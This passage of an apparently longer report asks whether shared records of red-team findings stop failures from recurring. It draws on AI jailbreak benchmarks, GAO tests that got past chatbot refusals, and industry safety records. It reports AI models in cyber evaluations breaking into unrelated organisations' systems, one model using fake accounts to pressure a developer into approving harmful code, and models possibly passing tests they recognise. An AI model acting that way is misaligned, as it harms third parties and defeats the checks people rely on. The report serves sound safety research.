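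The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the five judges have to agree. Opus 4.8 is slightly worse if one or two are enough, but Fable 5.1 is worse if three or more must agree. Fable 5 ranks best under every rule.

The update didn't bring back all of Opus 4.8's old failures. On cybersecurity requests, the two methods together succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.3 percent against Fable 5 and 1.2 percent against Fable 5.1, so most of that improvement lasted. The new failures were mainly on other topics. Persuasive rewrites of requests about crime and economic harm succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 15.7 percent against Fable 5.1. The weakness to persuasion therefore came back after the update, but the tendency to help people write exploits did not.

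This is the strongest evidence from AI systems for storing tests. A developer with 200 of these requests, chosen at random and rewritten once each, would have expected about one success on Fable 5 and about 15 on Fable 5.1. That difference would be hard to miss, and the test would be small enough to run before every release. Anthropic may have run a similar test and accepted the result for other reasons, such as answering more harmless questions. The study doesn't address sharing between teams, though every company renting the model inherits the change.

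A fix can also work in one area without solving the problem in related ones. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, compared two versions of Grok, SpaceXAI's model, in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers combined 67 publicly known or adapted techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer. They tried these attacks on requests about five groups of threats: chemical, biological, explosive, cyber, and radiological and nuclear. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one group.

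Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biological threats on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four groups, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as its predecessor or more, and the random attacks found more of them overall. The techniques were the same in all five groups, so whatever SpaceXAI changed seems to have blocked requests on one subject without blocking the techniques. Parcel would have the same problem if its developers taught it to refuse planted instructions about refunds but it still obeyed those about delivery addresses.

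This comparison measures how broad a fix was. It can't show whether SpaceXAI ignored a warning, because the company had almost no time to act on the first results: FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July. The counts are more likely to be too low than too high. When people checked a sample of the scores, they found that the automatic scorers had missed 24 percent of real successes and counted only 2 percent of failures as successes.

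Developers seem to block well-known attacks in their well-known forms, which would explain why results on old prompts keep improving in the version studies. Newly written prompts still work some of the time, and an update can make them work more often. A company that reruns only its oldest tests will see the improvement but miss the attacks that still work.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, while Franco broke it on several percent of requests. Both results can be true because an attack that works on one request in 20 counts as a success for Franco but falls far short of FAR.AI's 75 percent threshold. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers because they cost too much to run at the scale of its tests.

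Many of the individual rates are out of date because newer models have been released. The models in *Rapid Response* are from 2024 or earlier. FAR.AI's good result for Fable 5 may not hold for Fable 5.1, since Franco found that the update made a large difference. Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have also come out since FAR.AI tested the Grok and Gemini models. The safest conclusion from these studies is that robustness can rise or fall between versions, and can rise in some areas while falling in others. A retailer that rents a model should therefore rerun its tests after every update, including minor ones.

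### The same weakness at several companies

FAR.AI also compared different companies' models in July 2026. Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini, and again none were for the other two. FAR.AI estimates that someone using its tools could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini.

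According to Timm and colleagues, defences that other developers have described publicly and already use could prevent these failures. If they are right, two of the four companies remained open to attacks that their competitors had learned to stop. The defences may have been too expensive, blocked too many harmless requests or been a low priority, but the leaderboard doesn't show which. It does show that publishing a defence isn't enough to get other companies to adopt it, and the same may be true of recording a lesson in an internal repository.

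Timm and colleagues also expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well than adapted ones, because companies patch prompts that circulate widely. They expect the underlying technique to carry over from one model to another. Their test design assumes this and they did not measure it, but it agrees with Franco's results for fixed disguises and supports recording the weakness and the general technique along with the prompt.

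Known jailbreak techniques still work on many models that anyone can download. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight such models 264 prompts covering 11 kinds of harm, first unchanged and then combined with 11 widely known jailbreak techniques. The techniques raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1 to 18.7 percent. The increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, so the average increase for the five larger ones was close to zero.

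Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to attack prompts than to the original prompts. Their developers may have trained them to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, which would be a real but crude fix. The models may also have misunderstood the altered prompts, or the scorers may have made mistakes. The benchmark therefore measures how much protection models have against known attacks, but it doesn't show where that protection came from or whether developers learned from each other.

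In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research and audits for the US Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular AI services. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that every service produced a workable plan for a violent attack in under 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

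Every service had also refused a request, deleted information or suspended an account at some point. The investigators got past these safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques. The information in the plans wasn't new, but GAO says the services put it together in hours instead of weeks or months.

GAO gave each service only one of two scenarios and was looking for a single success, so its tests show that failures are possible but can't rank the services. GAO also tested the versions available in spring, so its results don't conflict with the July leaderboard, on which newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI did well. The methods differed too. FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance and had to work on most requests, while GAO's investigators had hours to try different approaches and needed only one plan.

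The GAO tests show that a broad weakness was common to several companies at the same time, which makes sharing worth trying, but they didn't evaluate a fix, a stored test or the sharing itself. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement about a year earlier, and all three still failed, as did SpaceXAI, which isn't a Forum member. These results don't establish that sharing failed, because the Forum doesn't publish which jailbreaks its members exchange, and outsiders can't tell whether these techniques were among them. One test per service also can't show whether the agreement had reduced the number of working jailbreaks.

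### When tests reached real systems

In several incidents in 2026, AI models taking part in security tests broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The incidents did not happen in the order the companies disclosed them, so the order of disclosure doesn't show that each company failed to learn from the one before.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters a real organisation's system during a test, and Anthropic doesn't notice |
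| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that several of its models broke out of a test environment and entered systems at Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to search the records of its own tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three cases |
| August | Anthropic finds the January case |
| 9 September | Anthropic describes all four cases |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, and *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) gives the search's start date. The January case came six months before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic found the other three by searching records of past tests, so they almost certainly preceded the announcement too. Anthropic therefore could not have prevented any of them by learning from OpenAI.

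OpenAI's disclosure did help Anthropic, which within nine days had identified three break-ins it hadn't known about. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that in two of the three cases, the organisations affected hadn't noticed either. Anthropic told them, suspended all cyber tests that might reach the public internet, and encouraged other AI companies to search their own records.

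The technical causes were different. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape from isolation, while Anthropic's models didn't need to escape. Horne (2026) draws the same contrast in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. If Anthropic had checked only for the same software flaw, it would have found nothing. It found the problem because it checked more broadly whether its own models had reached the internet during tests.

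This is the clearest example in the AI evidence of one organisation benefiting from another's finding. But it is a single case, with no similar company that hadn't heard the news for comparison, and it helped Anthropic discover old failures rather than prevent new ones. Anthropic might eventually have discovered them without OpenAI, although the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

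Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents to look through roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of tests that also had internet access, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found that group in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, which led them to the January case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

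All four cases happened in tests built by the same partner, with the same kind of mistake in the set-up, so they look like repeated failures inside one company. But nobody at Anthropic knew about the January case when the later tests ran, so there was no finding to share or put in a repository. An automatic alert whenever a supposedly isolated test contacted an outside address would have been more useful, because Anthropic could then have corrected the set-up in January, before the other three tests.

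The models' behaviour had been easier to foresee. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' tendencies to reason their way to a convenient conclusion and to accept harm to others in order to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, and had warned in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that this model, like Opus 4.6, sometimes took worrying actions to get round obstacles. The people who set up the tests could have treated those documents as a reason to check the internet connection themselves instead of relying on the instructions to the model. Nothing published shows whether they had read them. If they had, the problem was a failure to act on the findings, and better access to them would not have solved it.

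Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and a September report in The Indian Express. The announcement dates don't show that either company failed to apply an earlier lesson, because that would require a test run long enough after 21 July for someone to have checked the set-up first.

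In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported more unintended actions by Claude on real websites. Anthropic called their impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, it had suspended access only for cyber tests, which may have been too narrow a response. But only actions that took place after 30 July could count as repeats of a known failure.

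In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and in August it reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code. The obvious lesson from Anthropic's own cases, to isolate the test environment properly, would not have applied here.

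Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training, or from the newer models recognising more often that they are being tested. The answer matters for anyone who relies on stored tests, because a model that recognises a familiar test can pass it every time and still misbehave in ordinary use. The retailer can reduce this risk by making its retests look like normal work, with realistic customers and orders, and by checking Parcel's real refunds for the same failure.

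## Evidence from other industries on shared records of failure

Some of the failure records kept by airlines, space agencies, hospitals and software companies cover decades, so researchers can check whether failures became rarer after organisations had experienced and recorded them. Most AI red teaming programmes are only a few years old, which is too short for that kind of study. The evidence from the older industries is mixed, and much of it concerns how organisations learn from their own failures rather than from records shared with others.

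### Airlines that learned from varied accidents

American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in the late 1950s to 3.8 in the early 1980s, and most other large US airlines improved too. Aircraft, training and regulation also got better over those years, so the decline alone doesn't show that airlines learned from accident reports. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined whether an airline's later record depended on the causes of its earlier accidents and less serious incidents, using 1,346 of these events at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997.

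Two people read the federal investigators' reports and sorted the causes into 23 types, such as pilot error and maintenance error. The researchers measured how varied each accident's causes were with the index −Σ *P*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *P*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *P*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of causes that belong to type *i*. An accident with a single cause scores 0. An accident with two mechanical errors and one pilot error scores 0.64, and an accident with one mechanical, one pilot and one maintenance error scores 1.10.

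Airlines whose past events had more varied causes had fewer events afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in this variety was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4. The analysis controlled for each airline's size, age and profits, and for the number and severity of its earlier events.

Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that when an airline's accidents have varied causes, it looks beyond the last person who made a mistake. One executive told them about two accidents in the same year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace the covers on the engine drives. When the airline compared the two, it realised that its pressure for on-time departures had contributed to both. The retailer might make a similar discovery if one team skipped a retest, another dropped a filter, and someone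 noticed that both teams had been rushing to launch.

The same study gives little support to the idea that recording a failure prevents its repetition. Airlines that had experienced more accident causes of a given type did not have fewer causes of that type later, except in accidents with only one cause. This result may understate what the airlines learned, because the analysis may not have fully allowed for lasting differences between them. For example, an airline with chronically poor maintenance will have many maintenance errors in every period.

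Variety also mainly helped airlines that flew few types of aircraft, and the largest carriers got no measurable benefit from it. Airlines with mixed fleets improved as the whole industry flew more miles, so they may have learned from other companies' accidents. But technology improved and regulation tightened over the same years, and counting miles flown can't separate their effects from those of shared reports.

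### Rockets, liver transplants and a flaw in the usual method

Madsen and Desai reached a more optimistic conclusion about space launches in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). They analysed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year organisations still had 89 percent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes.

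*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) gives a good reason to doubt such results. The usual method uses the numbers of past successes and failures to predict whether an attempt will fail. Bennett and Snyder tried it on 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. Although there was nothing to learn, the method produced the result that every past failure made another one less likely.

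If the attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them, each group is a run of successes that ends with a failure, because the attempt after a failure belongs to the next group. Within a group, the failure always comes after the largest number of successes, so past successes seem to increase the risk of failure. Because the overall risk is constant, the method offsets this by making past failures seem to reduce the risk. The usual significance test is also unreliable here, since results that should occur by chance 5 percent of the time occurred closer to half the time.

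Bennett and Snyder list the launch study and the airline study among those with similar models, though they don't claim to have refuted either. The launch study seems more vulnerable to their criticism because it counts all past successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study used only the previous three years, and its main result concerns the variety of causes, not the number of failures. The 89 percent figure is therefore a poor basis for deciding how long a lesson will last.

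Bennett and Snyder examined 111,719 liver transplants performed in the United States between 1989 and 2011. When they applied the usual method to a subset of these, hospitals appeared to learn from patients' deaths. But about twice as much "learning" appeared when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with random ones.

With a corrected method, the apparent learning disappeared. When a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same hospital was no safer. The next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher than the usual risk of just over 1 percent, although the margin of error was wide. Deaths among earlier patients made no clear difference.

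This is strong evidence against quick, automatic learning inside a hospital, but much weaker evidence against sharing. The study covered only the next ten operations at the same hospital, so it could have missed lessons that took longer to apply. The analysis removed changes that affected every hospital in the same year, which would include the benefit of any lesson that spread nationally. Some patients also die because they were very ill, so the surgeons have nothing to correct.

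### A database that most managers didn't find useful

NASA's Lessons Learned Information System, online since 1994, closely resembles the collection of lessons that the retailer wants to build. Any manager can search it for what went wrong on earlier missions. In 2002, GAO's *NASA* reported that most managers couldn't identify a lesson that had helped their project. Only 23 percent had ever entered a lesson, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002), and managers found the database hard to search.

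NASA improved the search in its lessons-learned database and accepted lessons in more formats. Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General surveyed the managers of 28 missions launched between 2005 and 2011 for its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). Sixteen had used the database, but only six considered it useful. One manager had found nothing helpful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box." Twelve of the managers had contributed a lesson.

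The managers said that the entries were out of date or came from missions too unlike their own, and that nobody had budgeted time for writing new ones. NASA had also relaxed its rules. Managers once had to contribute lessons throughout a project, but from 2007 they had to do so only at the end, when years might have passed since the event and a different manager might be in charge.

Funding made little visible difference to how many lessons the centers contributed. Over three years, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons. The Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, although some of that money paid for services to the whole agency.

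More seriously, many lessons led to no action. At five of NASA's ten centres, no committee passed lessons to the system that tracked corrective action, and six centres didn't link lessons to their engineering standards. A lesson at those centres could prevent a failure only if a busy engineer took the time to look for it.

The audit measured how much people used the database, not whether failures recurred. A rarely used database could still be worth its cost, about $782,000 in 2011, if one search prevented the loss of a spacecraft. NASA's chief engineer defended the spending. But the audit also gives a reason to be wary of judging a repository by its size. In 2010 the number of new lessons rose from 23 to 94, and 78 of the 94 came from one centre writing up the Space Shuttle programme.

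### Security flaws that came back

Software security is a closer match for AI red teaming, because its failures also involve attackers. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Stone (2021) of Project Zero, Google's zero-day research team, reported in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* that 25 percent of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days from the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) put the figure for the whole year at 17 of 41.

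Stone's cases include all three kinds of repeated failure that concern the retailer.

| Kind of repeat | What happened |
|---|---|
| The flaw returned in the same system | Developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the software behind Apple's browser, in 2013. A change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022. |
| The same flaw was in another place | A flaw in Google's Pixel phones matched one in a different part of Linux. |
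| A variant got through | Developers of Windows and of Chromium, the software behind Chrome, blocked the route that an attack had used. Attackers reached the same flaw by another route. |

Stone judges that more thorough fixes and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days from early 2022. This judgment is based on an expert's reading of particular cases rather than an experiment, but the cases are detailed enough to make it convincing.

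It is harder to say whether the problem has grown. Google notes that the share of variants may have risen since 2020 partly because investigators became better at recognising them. These reviews also start from successful attacks, so they count the 17 flaws that came back but leave out every fix that worked. Without the total number of fixes, the failure rate is unknown. It would be 1.7% if developers had fixed 1,000 flaws and 50% if they had fixed 34.

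Preventing a whole type of flaw may work better than fixing each example. Browser flaws made up 15 of the 41 zero-days in 2022, when browser makers were adding several broad defences. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, less than a tenth of them in browsers. They take this as a sign that the defences work, but add that attackers may have become better at hiding. In business software and network equipment, they still found basic mistakes that developers have known how to avoid for years, such as failing to check input.

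### How organisations forget

Experience loses its value over time. Haunschild and Sullivan cite research by Linda Argote and others that found this decay in work organisations repeat often, such as manufacturing. They expected experience of rare and memorable events, such as accidents, to fade more slowly. Of the several possibilities they tested, the best fit used the past three years, counting last year's events in full, the previous year's at two thirds and the year before that at one third. Other choices led to similar conclusions, so the three years are only a rough guide.

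None of these studies directly compares how well people, routines and databases retain knowledge, but they show how each can lose it. NASA, for example, breaks up a project team soon after launch and gives its members other work. One manager said his team didn't need the database because it applied its lessons to the next satellite in the same series. That works well as long as the same team keeps building similar satellites, but it doesn't help other teams.

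A database keeps written lessons after staff leave, but NASA's managers seldom read them. Routines, such as engineering standards and tests before each release, affect even people who have never heard of the original failure. But routines can also disappear, as the WebKit fix did when someone changed the code. The retailer should turn a lesson into a design rule or a regression test whenever it can, and keep the written lesson to explain why the rule or test exists, so that nobody later removes it as pointless.

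### From a report to a change

The cases that went well, or could have, depended on someone finding the cause of the failure as well as reporting it. The airline with the two accidents changed its view of the problem only after it compared them, and the Windows and Chromium fixes failed because developers had blocked one way to exploit the flaw without repairing it. Stone recommends that developers also search for similar flaws elsewhere and check the proposed fix against the cause.

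Someone also has to be obliged to act on shared records. Haunschild and Sullivan recount that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had never made those changes.

Google describes a similar delay. In July 2022, a researcher told the Android security team about a flaw in a graphics component made by Arm, a chip designer. The team marked it "Won't Fix" because it affected only some devices, and referred it to Arm. Arm released a fix in October, and by November Google had found attackers using the flaw. Android's security update didn't include the fix until April 2023. Everyone who needed to know already did, so a better database wouldn't have helped. The same thing could happen at the retailer if the email filter's owners repaired it but Ledger's developers kept using the old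 version.

Giving feedback to people who report failures plausibly helps, but the evidence for it is weaker. Stone encourages companies to show a planned fix to the person who reported the flaw, who may notice that it leaves another way to exploit the flaw. She gives no figures for how much this helps. Blame probably discourages people from reporting failures at all. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organisations' failures really deserved blame. The executives usually said 2 to 5 percent, but that their organisations treated 70 to 90 percent as blameworthy.

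### How far the comparison with AI holds

An aircraft part or a conventional program usually fails in the same way under the same conditions, while a language model may fail only once in a hundred tries. One team's clean result is therefore less useful to others than it would be in conventional software, but pooled counts are more useful. A team needs about 300 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing a failure that rare. A team that makes 60 is more likely than not to miss it, but five such teams can reach 300 together if they test the same model under similar conditions.

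AI products can change within weeks, whereas airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades. A stored prompt or a measured success rate is likely to go out of date much sooner than a lesson about de-icing, so the three years in the airline study are probably too long for such records. But each change can also undo a fix, so regression tests become more useful when a product changes often. The WebKit flaw came back after one bad change in three years, and Parcel's developers may make dozens of changes in that time.

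Attackers adapt to defences, unlike physical hazards such as ice on a wing. When browsers became harder to attack, Google saw many attackers move to other parts of the device. The airline results may therefore overstate how much shared records help against attackers, although they remain relevant to failures that ordinary users cause by accident. Because attackers adapt, it is less useful to store an exact attack and more useful to describe the weakness behind it. Speed also matters more. Google found that attackers increasingly exploit the same flaws, so a quick warning followed by a thorough fix can stop several of them at once.

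Red team findings also differ from accidents in that nobody has been hurt, which makes them far more plentiful. The 310 airlines had 1,346 accidents and incidents in 15 years, while Microsoft's AI red team alone reported hundreds of findings in one year. So many cases should make it easier to see which weaknesses several products share. The findings can also be realistic. Google says security researchers sometimes report a flaw that attackers were already using, so a fix prompted by a test can end a real attack.

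But organisations may take a failure less seriously when it does no damage. The launch study found that they learned little from near misses, according to strategy+business, which gives NASA's shuttles as an example. Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during a launch in 2002, and NASA barely investigated because the mission succeeded. The following year the same kind of failure destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven, and investigators recommended 29 changes. A red team finding is at most a near miss, so without an owner and a deadline it may get as little attention as the Atlantis foam did.
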